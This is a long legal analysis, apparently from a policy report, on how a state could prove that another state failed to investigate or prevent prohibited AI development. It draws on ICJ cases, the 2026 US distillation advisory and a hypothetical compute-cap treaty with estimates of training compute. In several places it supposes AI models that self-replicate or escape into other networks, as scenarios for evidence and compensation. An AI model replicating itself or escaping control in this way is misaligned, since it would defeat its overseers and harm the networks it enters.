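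In paragraphs 160 to 164 of *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice largely agreed with Uruguay. The court held that precaution might help to interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof, and that nothing in the treaty divided the burden equally. Under the ordinary rule, each side had to prove the facts it asserted. Argentina, as the applicant, was expected to submit the relevant evidence first, but Uruguay should co-operate by providing "such evidence as may be in its possession" that could help to resolve the dispute.

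This is the main authority for a duty to co-operate in evidence, and it is rather limited. The court did not say what should follow if a state fails to co-operate. An accusing state also cannot file a bare allegation and wait for the host state to complete its case. In the laboratory example, the host state's silence would begin to look significant only after the accusing state had submitted the former employee's statement, the network records and an expert's explanation of why they suggest self-replication.

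Treaty drafters can also learn from Uruguay's argument not to expect a general reference to precaution to change the burden of proof. They could instead require a host state that fails to investigate a documented allegation to prove that no prohibited system exists. This would be less drastic than reversing the burden in every case, because a government could keep the ordinary rule by investigating properly.

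### Records that only the company holds

The word "possession" in paragraph 163 is a problem when the decisive evidence belongs to a private firm. A regulator's inspection report and any training log it has copied are plainly in the state's possession. But if the log exists only on the laboratory's servers, the host state can say that it has nothing to produce. The Court did not settle this in *Pulp Mills*, because Uruguay's environmental agency already had a large body of data about the mill.

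The narrow reading would reward host states for failing to collect evidence, because a regulator that had never asked for files could truthfully say it had none, while a careful regulator would have some to hand over. It would also let a host state deny possession of the logs if its regulator held only their cryptographic fingerprints.

In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act that occurred on its territory, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Up to a point, it may have to say how it used the "means of information and inquiry at its disposal". A legal power to demand a company's logs seems to be one of those means. The host state might not have to produce a log it has never held, but it should have to say whether it asked for the log, what the company replied and why it did not go further.

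Commercial arbitrators often deal with this problem by ordering a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody or control". A red-line treaty could use the same words and also cover records that a government has the legal power to obtain. Without such wording, it seems safer to treat a state's failure to use that power as evidence of poor diligence than to treat the state as if it held the company's files.

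### How the judges decided what Albania knew

Britain made three arguments about the mines that struck two of its destroyers on 22 October 1946. It suggested that Albania had laid them, but barely tried to prove this, because Albania had no navy and only a few launches and motor boats. It mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement. A former Yugoslav officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships at Sibenik a few days earlier. The judges sent experts to Sibenik to check his account, and concluded that what he had seen did not prove where the mines had gone and that the rest of his story was second-hand. Finally, Britain argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them.

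The International Court of Justice first held, in Albania's favour, that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that it knew, or should have known, about an unlawful act there. Control creates no presumption of responsibility and does not shift the burden of proof. But it often prevents the injured state from getting direct proof, so the court allowed that state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

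Two sets of facts persuaded the majority, the first being Albania's behaviour before and after the explosions. Albania had watched the channel closely since May 1946, when a coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers, and it insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. Shortly before the explosions, its look-outs had orders to report every movement. After British minesweepers found the minefield, Albania protested to the UN about the sweeping but not about the mines, although secret minelaying in its waters would have been a far more serious violation of its sovereignty. Albania also held no inquiry into the explosions, whereas Greece immediately set up a commission to investigate them.

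The other facts concerned what a look-out could have seen. The nearest mine was about 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent between two and two and a half hours in the area. In January 1949 the experts tested visibility from St George's Monastery, one of the look-out posts. On a moonless night they saw and heard a small motor ship with its lights out. They reported that coastguards keeping a normal watch in normal weather must have noticed the operation.

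The majority concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The court relaxed the rule about what kind of evidence Britain could use, but it still required inferences that "leave no room for reasonable doubt". Indirect evidence carries most weight when several linked facts lead to a single conclusion.

Five of the sixteen judges voted against holding Albania responsible. The Soviet judge Krylov objected in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov (translation)* (1949) that the experts had worked on a calm, clear night and had known when the test ship would leave harbour. Coastguards might have faced rain, and the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery. He also thought it unfair to infer guilt from the clumsy diplomacy of a new government with no experience of foreign affairs. He wrote, "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities." Another dissenter,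 Badawi Pasha, warned in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha (translation)* that judges can make mistakes when they interpret separate facts and fit them into a theory of responsibility.

Krylov had a good point about the weather, because the court did not know when the mines were laid, let alone the conditions that night. His objection is less convincing on Albania's behaviour. Inexperience might explain a badly drafted telegram, but it hardly explains why a government so protective of its waters showed no interest in who had mined them. A commentary on the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case*, suggests that the court's approach to evidence in practice shifted the burden of proof. That may be true of Albania's knowledge, but Britain still had to prove that the minefield existed, that it was recent and that its mines had caused the damage.

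### Why an AI model is harder to prove than a minefield

Britain benefited greatly from having physical evidence. Its minesweepers had cut 22 mines, and it had sent two of them to Malta for examination. An accusing state in an AI case usually has no comparable evidence, so it may have to prove by inference both that the prohibited system exists and that the host government knew about it.

*Corfu Channel* is more useful for proving knowledge. Suppose the host government regularly receives the data centre's electricity data, its officials visited the laboratory during the suspected training run, and it had already questioned the company about self-replication. If the government then responded to the accusation by protesting about foreign spying, but never asked the laboratory whether the allegation was true, its conduct would look much like Albania's.

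Proving that the system exists is harder. A burst of traffic from a data centre does not lead to a single conclusion, since it may be an ordinary backup. The inference is stronger if a former engineer describes the same event, a leaked test report gives the same date and the power use matches a training run of the alleged size. The best evidence would be a copy of the model on a machine in the accusing state, where that state's experts could examine it as the Royal Navy examined the mines.

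Britain tried to collect the evidence itself. On 12 and 13 November 1946 it swept the Corfu Channel for mines, although Albania had refused to allow this in its waters. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines before anyone removed them. The International Court of Justice unanimously rejected this argument and held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. The judges thought such a right of intervention would in practice belong to the most powerful states and could easily pervert the administration of justice. They regarded Albania's complete failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance, but not as an excuse for Britain's action.

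Yet the judges used the mines as evidence against Albania. An accusing state that hacks into a laboratory to copy its logs might therefore win its claim against the host state but be found in breach itself. It should not count on winning that claim, because a log file is much easier to forge than a naval mine, and the host state would certainly say that the intruder had altered it.

### Asking for the documents

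A lawful way to get the logs is to ask the judges to request them. Article 49 of the ICJ's Statute lets the court call on the parties to produce any document or supply any explanation, and requires it to take formal note of a refusal. Article 62 of the court's Rules lets the judges do this at any time, seek information themselves and arrange for witnesses to attend. But the court cannot fine a state that refuses, and it has no power over a private laboratory. Under Article 44 of the Statute, it must go through the host government to obtain evidence in that country.

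The judges have used these powers cautiously. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania claimed that the British warships had been on a hostile mission and had no right to pass through the channel as they did. The court asked Britain for the orders known as XCU, which a British commander had mentioned in a report about Albanian coastal defences. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them.

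The International Court of Justice drew no adverse inference from Britain's refusal to produce the orders. It said that it could not know what they contained, and that the refusal did not justify any conclusion different from the one the events suggested. Witnesses had testified that the ships' guns were in their normal peacetime position, and the squadron had not opened fire even after two ships hit mines. The Court held that the passage was lawful. Judge Krylov noted that Britain had not produced the orders and concluded that the passage was unlawful, because the ships had observed the coastal defences and displayed naval power.

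The majority held Albania's silence against it but not Britain's refusal. A reasonable explanation is that the judges had plenty of other evidence about the British passage and very little direct evidence about the minelaying. Even so, a host state could cite the British example to argue that pleading national security should not count against it.

In its genocide case against Serbia at the International Court of Justice, Bosnia wanted the records of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, which might have shown how far Belgrade had directed the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia had blacked out parts of them as military secrets. In December 2005 Bosnia asked the court to call for documents, and in January 2006 it narrowed the request to the redacted passages. The court declined at that stage but reserved the right to ask for them later. Bosnia tried again at the hearings and argued that Serbia's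 refusal should reverse the burden of proof on attribution.

The International Court of Justice again refused to call for the full documents. It pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the judges might draw their own conclusions, and the judgment did not state any. Without a request from the court, Serbia had nothing to refuse, so the provision on taking formal note of a refusal did not apply.

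The court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, dissented. IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* quotes him as saying that the court "regrettably" failed to use its power under Article 49, and that one could reasonably have expected the documents to shed light on the case. His criticism seems right, because a court should be reluctant to find attribution unproven without reading the documents most likely to prove or disprove it.

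An accusing state in an AI case could distinguish the *Genocide* judgment on the facts, because Bosnia could draw on evidence from years of criminal trials, whereas no other tribunal will have examined the laboratory's engineers under oath. The accusing state should ask early for a few specific documents, such as the test results for a named model in a named month. It should also explain what each document would prove and why it cannot get the information elsewhere. If the judges then request the documents and the host state refuses, the refusal will at least be on the record.

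Confidentiality is a real problem because, under Article 43 of the ICJ's Statute, each party receives a copy of every document the other produces. A host state that sends the judges a training log therefore also sends it to the accusing state. Hearings are also public unless the court decides otherwise. A red-line treaty could provide for a neutral expert at this stage too, so that both sides received only the relevant facts. A host state that rejected this arrangement would find it much harder to cite trade secrets as its reason for producing nothing.

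### When silence counts against a state

In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice qualified the ordinary rule on the burden of proof. The authorities in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had arrested Diallo, a Guinean businessman, in November 1995 and later expelled him. Guinea said that officials had denied him the procedural protections he was entitled to. A claimant cannot easily prove that something did not happen, but a public authority that followed the proper procedure can usually produce documents to show it.

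Records showed that Diallo had entered detention on 5 November and left it on 10 January. The Congolese government said that it had released him after two days and rearrested him around the new year, but it could not produce any documents about either event. The court therefore found that he had spent 66 days in continuous detention.

The ruling also helps respondents. Guinea alleged a further detention from 14 January but offered no evidence for it, and had earlier given the date as 17 January. The court accepted only the period from 25 January, which the Congolese government had admitted. It also warned that a missing document does not always prove a breach, because not every duty normally produces paperwork, and records may disappear over time.

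*Diallo* helps an accusing state most on the question of whether the host state investigated. An outsider can hardly prove a negative fact such as "nobody inspected the laboratory", while a government that did inspect it should have a report, a letter or at least a diary entry. *Diallo* helps much less in proving that the laboratory trained a prohibited system, because that claim concerns a private company's conduct, about which the host government may have no special knowledge.

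The European Court of Human Rights draws adverse inferences quite readily. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to give the court all the facilities it needs for its investigations, and the court's rules expressly allow it to draw inferences when a party withholds evidence. In *Timurtaş v. Turkey* (2000), a father produced a photocopy of what he said was a military report recording his missing son's capture. Turkey denied that the photocopy was genuine but refused to show the court the document with the same reference number, saying that document was secret. The court inferred that the photocopy was authentic. An accusing state with a leaked laboratory report would want to make the same argument if the host state withheld the original.

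The court has also applied this approach in a case between states. Georgia alleged that Russia had ordered mass expulsions of Georgians in 2006, and Russia refused to produce the official circulars, again on grounds of secrecy. In 2014 the court found that Russia had failed in its duty to co-operate, and it presumed that Georgia's account of the circulars' contents was credible.

These precedents apply only partly to AI. Many of them concern people who disappeared in the custody of soldiers or police, where the state controlled both the events and the evidence. A host government does not have that control over a private laboratory. The convention also creates a specific duty to co-operate with the court, and neither the United States nor China is a party to it. The ICJ has no equally firm rule or practice, so a red-line treaty should expressly empower its tribunal to draw adverse inferences.

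No ruling settles how a host state's silence would count in an AI case. The table gives a cautious reading of the precedents.

| What the host state does | What a tribunal might infer | What would still need proof |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds its own inspection report | The report does not support its defence on the disputed point | Whether the model meets the treaty's definition |
| Never uses its power to demand the logs | It did not investigate properly | What the logs contain |
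| Demands the logs, but the laboratory challenges the order in court | Little against the state, if it pursues the case promptly | Nearly everything about the laboratory |
| Ignores a warning, after which the laboratory deletes the logs | It failed to preserve evidence | Who ordered the deletion, and what was lost |

An adverse inference works best when it fills a small gap in an already strong case. If three independent witnesses say that a model copied itself during a test and the host state refuses to release the test report, the tribunal can reasonably infer that the report confirms their account. If the only evidence is a rumour, the same refusal proves very little, since governments also withhold documents that contain nothing incriminating.

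### What the accusing state could win

A claimant who proves that a host state was careless may still receive no money. The International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. A state can breach that duty even if its best efforts would have failed, but compensation required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's failure and the deaths. The court therefore had to find that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. It could not, so it granted only a declaration that Serbia had broken its obligation.

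An accusing state would face the same question about an escaped model. If the host regulator had inspected the laboratory in March, would it have found the dangerous system and stopped it before it spread in May? A capable laboratory might have hidden the system from the inspectors. Causation is easier to prove when the host state failed to warn. In *Corfu Channel*, Albanian look-outs reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, and the International Court of Justice held that the authorities could have used that time to warn the ships. The court later ordered Albania to pay £843,947 in compensation. If a host government knew that a model had escaped and said nothing for two days, the accusing state might be able to show which of its networks a prompt warning would have saved.

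The court has relaxed the causal test in one special situation, military occupation. When it assessed compensation in 2022 for the war in the Congo, it required Uganda to show that particular injuries in Ituri, a district Uganda had occupied, did not result from Uganda's failure to control armed groups there. An occupying army has far more control over a district than a regulator has over a company, so an accusing state should not expect the court to relax the test in a case about a private AI developer.

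An older case shows that a tribunal can award damages for a state's omission itself. In 1918 a dismissed employee shot Byron Janes, the American superintendent of a mine in Mexico, in front of several witnesses. The local police were slow to organise a pursuit, and the killer was never caught, although the authorities learned that he was staying nearby. In the *Janes* claim (1926), a commission set up by the United States and Mexico held Mexico responsible for failing to pursue the killer, but not for the murder. It treated the failure as a separate wrong that caused its own harm, including the family's distress and indignity, and awarded $12,000 for that harm.

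By this reasoning, an accusing state could claim for losses caused by the failure to investigate, even if it could not claim for everything the laboratory did. Those losses might be evidence that disappeared, or the expense of keeping hospitals offline because nobody would say whether the model was contained. Such losses are hard to value, and the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators set a discouraging precedent when they refused to reimburse the United States for its investigations.

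An order to investigate may be more useful than compensation. In the *Genocide* case, Serbia had failed to co-operate fully with the war crimes tribunal, and General Ratko Mladić was still at large. The International Court of Justice declared that Serbia must immediately take effective steps to hand over the accused and co-operate. It could do so because the duty was still outstanding. A duty to investigate an AI laboratory also remains outstanding while the logs and the model exist, so a tribunal could require the host state to perform it by a fixed date.

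To enforce the order, the winning state can ask the UN Security Council to act, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The United States vetoed one in 1986, when Nicaragua sought compliance with the judgment it had won against the United States.

### Acting without a judgment

An accusing state with no court to go to may consider countermeasures. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, an injured state may suspend some of its own obligations, such as a commitment to share technology, to make the other state comply with the law. It must normally call on the host state to comply, give notice of the measures and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and they may not involve force, such as bombing a data centre, or violate fundamental human rights.

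Countermeasures are risky when the facts are uncertain. The International Law Commission warned in its commentary that a state takes them at its own peril. If a state suspends a trade agreement because it believes the host state is shielding a prohibited system, and a tribunal later finds no breach, the suspension is itself unlawful, even if the belief was honest. The suspending state may then owe the host state compensation.

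There is also some doubt about which states may take countermeasures. Every party to a red-line treaty would probably have an interest in compliance, and the ICJ has allowed states to sue over shared obligations of this kind without having suffered special harm. But the International Law Commission left open whether such states may also take countermeasures. A government that has suffered no damage would have a weaker case for taking them than one whose networks the model had entered.

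Before it takes that risk, an accusing state can use unfriendly measures that are lawful whether or not it can prove a breach. It can recall its ambassador, end voluntary co-operation or, if its trade commitments allow, exclude the developer's products from its market.

If the accusing state does resort to countermeasures, it should base them on the breach it can prove best, which will seldom be the existence of the prohibited system. If a treaty requires an investigation and the host state has not answered a documented allegation and two reminders, a failure to investigate would be much easier to prove, because the accusing state would have most of the evidence in its own files.

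## Two accusations followed from start to finish

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying capabilities from American AI models, and China rejected the accusation the next day. The case is a useful test because one government publicly accused private AI developers in another country and apparently got no investigation. It is not a red-line case, since no treaty prohibits what the companies allegedly did and the agencies did not accuse them of building a forbidden system. An invented case about a treaty that limits the size of training runs can show how much a clear rule would change.

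### What the American agencies alleged

The accusation concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made it in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies said they did this "likely with Chinese government awareness".

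For DeepSeek, the agencies listed 12 American models and nine kinds of capability, from legal work to creative writing. They alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But the entries for these two companies give conclusions without the account records or requests that would let an outsider check them. The agencies also gave no basis for their view of what the Chinese government knew.

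Some of the details look wrong. The agencies said DeepSeek's extraction took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither model could have helped train the original version of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download under a permissive licence. These mistakes do not refute the main allegation, but a government that wanted to contest the advisory's facts could have started with them.

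American companies had published some figures of their own. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February that more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it traced to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reported that Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million of its exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic can see who asked its model what, but only the Chinese companies can show whether they trained their own models on the answers.

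The agencies recommended that American developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation, and share intelligence with one another. The recommendations included no requests to China.

### China's reply

Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to its self-reliance. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions.

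The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson said the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that distil Chinese models. The ministry offered professional discussions with the United States, but promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

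China's legal point is strong. The agencies alleged that the companies had violated American developers' terms of use, which are private contracts, and identified no obligation that China owed the United States. They also conceded that distillation is a legitimate technique. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and others who say the companies trained models on their work illegally. A government also has reason to be wary of accusations from a country whose companies compete with the accused.

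The reply is much weaker on the facts. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry did not dispute any of the allegations against particular companies or the account of how they routed their requests. Moonshot had at least answered an earlier version of the accusation in July, when it told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture.

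An investigator could have tested that answer. Fable 5 was off the market from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Moonshot therefore had only short periods to collect and use Fable's answers, and its training records for those weeks would probably show whether it did. Neither Chinese ministry announced an inquiry in its reply, and no inquiry seems to have become public since.

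The United States threatened sanctions in July, but by mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that other forms of pressure, namely new US limits on overseas data centres and tighter blocking by OpenAI and Anthropic, were delaying Chinese releases. A company can refuse a customer, and a state can usually restrict its own exports, without proving that China broke international law.

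### Which right China could have violated

The United States would have the most trouble with this question. A breach of Anthropic's terms of use may give Anthropic a claim against Moonshot, but it does not by itself give the United States a claim against China. The general duty of prevention also helps little, because the alleged loss is commercial and it is disputed whether the duty extends beyond environmental harm.

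Trade law is probably the best candidate. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let people protect secret commercial information against those who obtain it dishonestly, which can include by breach of contract. Both countries are members, and either can bring the other before a panel without fresh consent. But the United States would have to show that the information was secret, and developers sell their models' answers to millions of customers. It would have a better argument about the reasoning a model produces before it answers, if the developer kept that reasoning hidden. The agencies alleged that Chinese companies extracted such reasoning.

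Even then, Article 39 mainly requires China to provide legal protection. The United States would have a stronger case if an American developer had sued in a Chinese court and the court had refused to consider its evidence. China could also stall a ruling against it by appealing, because the organisation's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

### What awareness would prove

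Even if the agencies are right that the Chinese government knew about the distillation, that knowledge would not make it China's own act, because the test in *Nicaragua* requires instructions, direction or effective control. CyberScoop describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. Tacit encouragement would not meet the test either, just as Khomeini's general encouragement was not enough in *Tehran Hostages*. Nor has China since adopted the conduct as its own. It defended distillation as a technique but called the specific accusations unfounded.

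Some Chinese distillation may be easier to attribute to the state. Reuters reviewed research papers and found that people linked to the People's Liberation Army and other military institutions used the technique widely, according to a story carried by MyJoyOnline. An army is a state organ, so its researchers' official work is state conduct. But that would not establish who directed the six companies, and the United States would still have to identify the rule that the army's researchers broke.

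Awareness is more useful for due diligence. It would satisfy the knowledge requirement, and China's broad powers over companies on its territory would satisfy the capacity requirement. But the duty itself is missing. A government that knows about conduct but has no international obligation to stop it does not breach international law by allowing it to continue.

The word "likely" would also trouble a court. In the American intelligence agencies' standard vocabulary, it means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. If it has that meaning here, the wording allows up to a 45 per cent chance that Beijing did not know.

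### Whether the advisory was adequate notice

The advisory certainly put China on notice of the allegation, since two ministries replied within a day. It was probably specific enough to meet the *Ukraine v. Russia* threshold for starting an investigation, because it named companies, models and methods that officials could check.

However, the advisory was not a request to China. The ministry's own press question, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), described it as recommending defensive measures to US companies. Unlike Adams's note to Britain about the *Alabama*, the advisory did not state what the United States wanted. It also identified no obligation, so it could not have served as the formal demand that normally precedes countermeasures. The two governments may have exchanged more precise messages in private.

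The United States already had a better basis for a request. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to co-operate with requests to investigate cybercrime from their territory, and to update each other on the results as appropriate. This was a political commitment, and China could deny that asking a chatbot questions through a reseller is cybercrime. But if the United States had sent a diplomatic note citing the agreement, attached a sample of Anthropic's account records and asked China to examine Kimi K3's training data, China would have found it much harder to respond with a statement about self-reliance.

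### A treaty with a number in it

Now suppose that the host state and the accusing state have joined a treaty that bans any training run above 5 × 10^26 operations unless the host state has notified the other parties in advance. Each party must take all appropriate measures to make companies on its territory obey the ban, and must promptly investigate a documented allegation, whether or not it proves correct. A party may withhold sensitive details in good faith. The ICJ can hear disputes, but the treaty does not mention adverse inferences.

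Outside observers then suspect a private data centre. They use satellite images of its cooling equipment and the capacity of its electricity connection to estimate that it drew 150 megawatts for 90 days. The accusing state can prove from its own files that it received no notice of a run there, but it still has to prove that there was a run and that the run was too big.

A megawatt is a million joules a second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. The site therefore used about 1.17 × 10^15 joules. If its computers performed between 2.5 × 10^11 and 7.5 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, the total was between 2.9 × 10^26 and 8.7 × 10^26, a range that includes the limit of 5 × 10^26.

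Nvidia's published specifications broadly support the efficiency figures. A server with eight of its H100 chips can perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which is 7.8 × 10^11 operations per joule. Real training is much less efficient. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, and cooling and other overheads add a fifth to the electricity used, the figure falls to about 2.6 × 10^11. On the same assumptions, the newer GB200 system, a rack of 72 chips that draws roughly 120 kilowatts, is about twice as efficient. It can also train with less precise 8-bit numbers, which doubles its maximum speed, though the chips may then spend more time waiting for data.

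| Hardware and arithmetic | Share of maximum speed | Useful operations per joule | Operations in 90 days | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 2.6 × 10^11 | 3.0 × 10^26 | Below the limit |
| GB200, 16-bit | 40% | 5.0 × 10^11 | 5.8 × 10^26 | Above the limit |
| GB200, 8-bit | 30% | 7.5 × 10^11 | 8.7 × 10^26 | Above the limit |

A GB200 site that kept its chips 40 per cent busy in 8-bit arithmetic would exceed the upper figure, reaching about 1.2 × 10^27 operations, and more recent chips could do more. Less efficient hardware could fall below the lower figure. The range is reasonable for a site built with equipment from about 2023 to 2025, but the accusing state should state its assumption about the equipment's age in its letter.

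The run crossed the limit if the site's efficiency exceeded about 4.3 × 10^11 operations per joule. Whether it did may depend on which chips are in the building, which satellite images can't show. It also depends on what the chips were doing. With GB200s in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would fall below the limit if more than about 14 per cent of the electricity went to other work, such as answering customers' questions. Overestimating the power by about 20 per cent would alone have nearly the same effect.

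More satellite images will not remove these doubts. The developer's purchase records identify the chips, and its scheduling logs show which jobs ran on them and for how long. The host state can obtain both, so its response largely determines what a tribunal can decide.

### The host state investigates and documents the result

In the first version, the host state orders the company within two days to preserve its records, and sends inspectors the following week. They find about 98,000 H100 chips, which would draw roughly 150 megawatts with cooling. The scheduling logs show one large training run that occupied nearly the whole site and performed 3.0 × 10^26 operations.

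The inspectors then check the total a second way. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses on a given token) per token of training text. The company's model has 500 billion active parameters and trained on 100 trillion tokens, which also gives 3.0 × 10^26 operations. The host state sends the accusing state a signed report with these figures, the dates of the inspection and a general account of the method. It withholds the training text and the settings that made the run efficient.

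A tribunal could find on this record that the host state had properly investigated the allegation, and that the accusing state had not proved a breach of the ban. The two calculations use different records, and the measured electricity makes a second large run at the same site unlikely. The tribunal could not rule out that the company had continued the same training in another country. It would also be relying on the host state's inspectors unless a neutral expert had repeated the count.

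The inspectors might instead find GB200s and a run of 5.8 × 10^26 operations. The accusing state could then use the host state's own report to prove the size of the run. But the treaty requires the host state to take appropriate measures, so the company's violation would not automatically put the host state in breach. The tribunal would have to examine what the regulator did before the accusation. The host state would have a good defence if the regulator had required developers to declare large runs and compared their declarations with electricity use, but the company had supplied false figures. It would have almost no defence if the regulator had approved the run and forgotten to notify anyone.

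An honest host state has some reason to report bad news because it answers only for its own lack of care, though the finding may be embarrassing and the company may face a penalty at home. If the state had instead promised a result in the treaty, with words such as "no unnotified run shall take place", the same report would be an admission of breach, and officials would have a strong motive not to investigate.

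### The host state only denies it

In the second version, the host state replies in one sentence that no company on its territory has violated the treaty. The state does not say whether anyone visited the site, and it answers two reminders with the same sentence.

The accusing state has a good chance of proving a failure to investigate. Its letter documented the allegation with a location, dates and a calculation. Under *Diallo*, the host state's inability to produce any record of an inspection would count against it. The tribunal could declare a breach and order an investigation by a fixed date. An early order to preserve the logs would matter more than almost anything in the final judgment.

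The tribunal could not find that the run exceeded the limit. Even if every efficiency between 2.5 × 10^11 and 7.5 × 10^11 were equally likely, the chance that the run was too large would be about 64 per cent. That is enough to justify an inspection, but well short of the standard of proof in *Corfu Channel*. The tribunal could not fill in the missing efficiency figure by drawing an adverse inference from the host state's silence, because a government that never asked for the logs does not know what they contain.

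The accusing state can improve its case without the host state's help. If the manufacturer's sales records show that about 1,000 GB200 racks went to the site, the lowest estimates become much less plausible. If a former engineer also testifies that nearly all the racks worked on one model for three months, the facts begin to lead to a single conclusion, and the denial looks worse. If the accusing state had only the energy estimate, the judges would probably find no more than a failure to investigate.

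The accusing state also should not expect compensation for the run itself, because an unnotified training run that stayed inside its data centre has harmed nobody. *Trail Smelter* suggests that the state would not recover the cost of its own inquiries either.

### The host state pleads security

In the third version, the host state answers that the data centre also does defence work and that any figure about its computers would help an enemy. This answer should be taken more seriously than the bare denial, because it may well be true. An enemy who knew the total number of operations could combine it with the power estimate to work out roughly how efficient the site is.

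But the plea concerns disclosure, and the treaty also requires an investigation. The host state's own inspectors can hold security clearances, so secrecy hardly explains a failure to send them. A tribunal could therefore ask whether anyone investigated, when, and with what powers to see the records. If the host state answered those questions and described its findings in general terms, it might well have met its duties, even if it withheld every technical figure. If it refused to say whether an inquiry had taken place, the tribunal could find a failure to investigate, much as it could after the bare denial.

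The judges could also call for the logs and formally note any refusal. The ICJ's handling of Britain's naval orders and Serbia's redacted records gives them little support for going further than that. So the tribunal still could not decide whether the run had crossed the limit.

A neutral expert could avoid much of this difficulty, because the treaty's question has a yes or no answer. The expert could examine the logs inside the data centre and report only whether any single unnotified run exceeded 5 × 10^26 operations, which would reveal far less than handing over the logs. A host state that rejected even this would have trouble showing that it was withholding information in good faith, although its refusal would not prove that such a run had taken place.

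Pleading security also carries a risk for the host state. If it insists that the run was secret defence work, the accusing state will ask who ordered it. A contract in which the defence ministry had specified the run would satisfy the test of instructions. The violation of the ban would then be the host state's own act, and the state could not defend itself by showing that its regulator had taken reasonable care. The plea alone would not prove that the ministry ordered the run, since a company can do secret work for a ministry in one hall and train a commercial model in the next. The host state could say that this happened, but it would then have to explain why it could not disclose the size of the commercial run.
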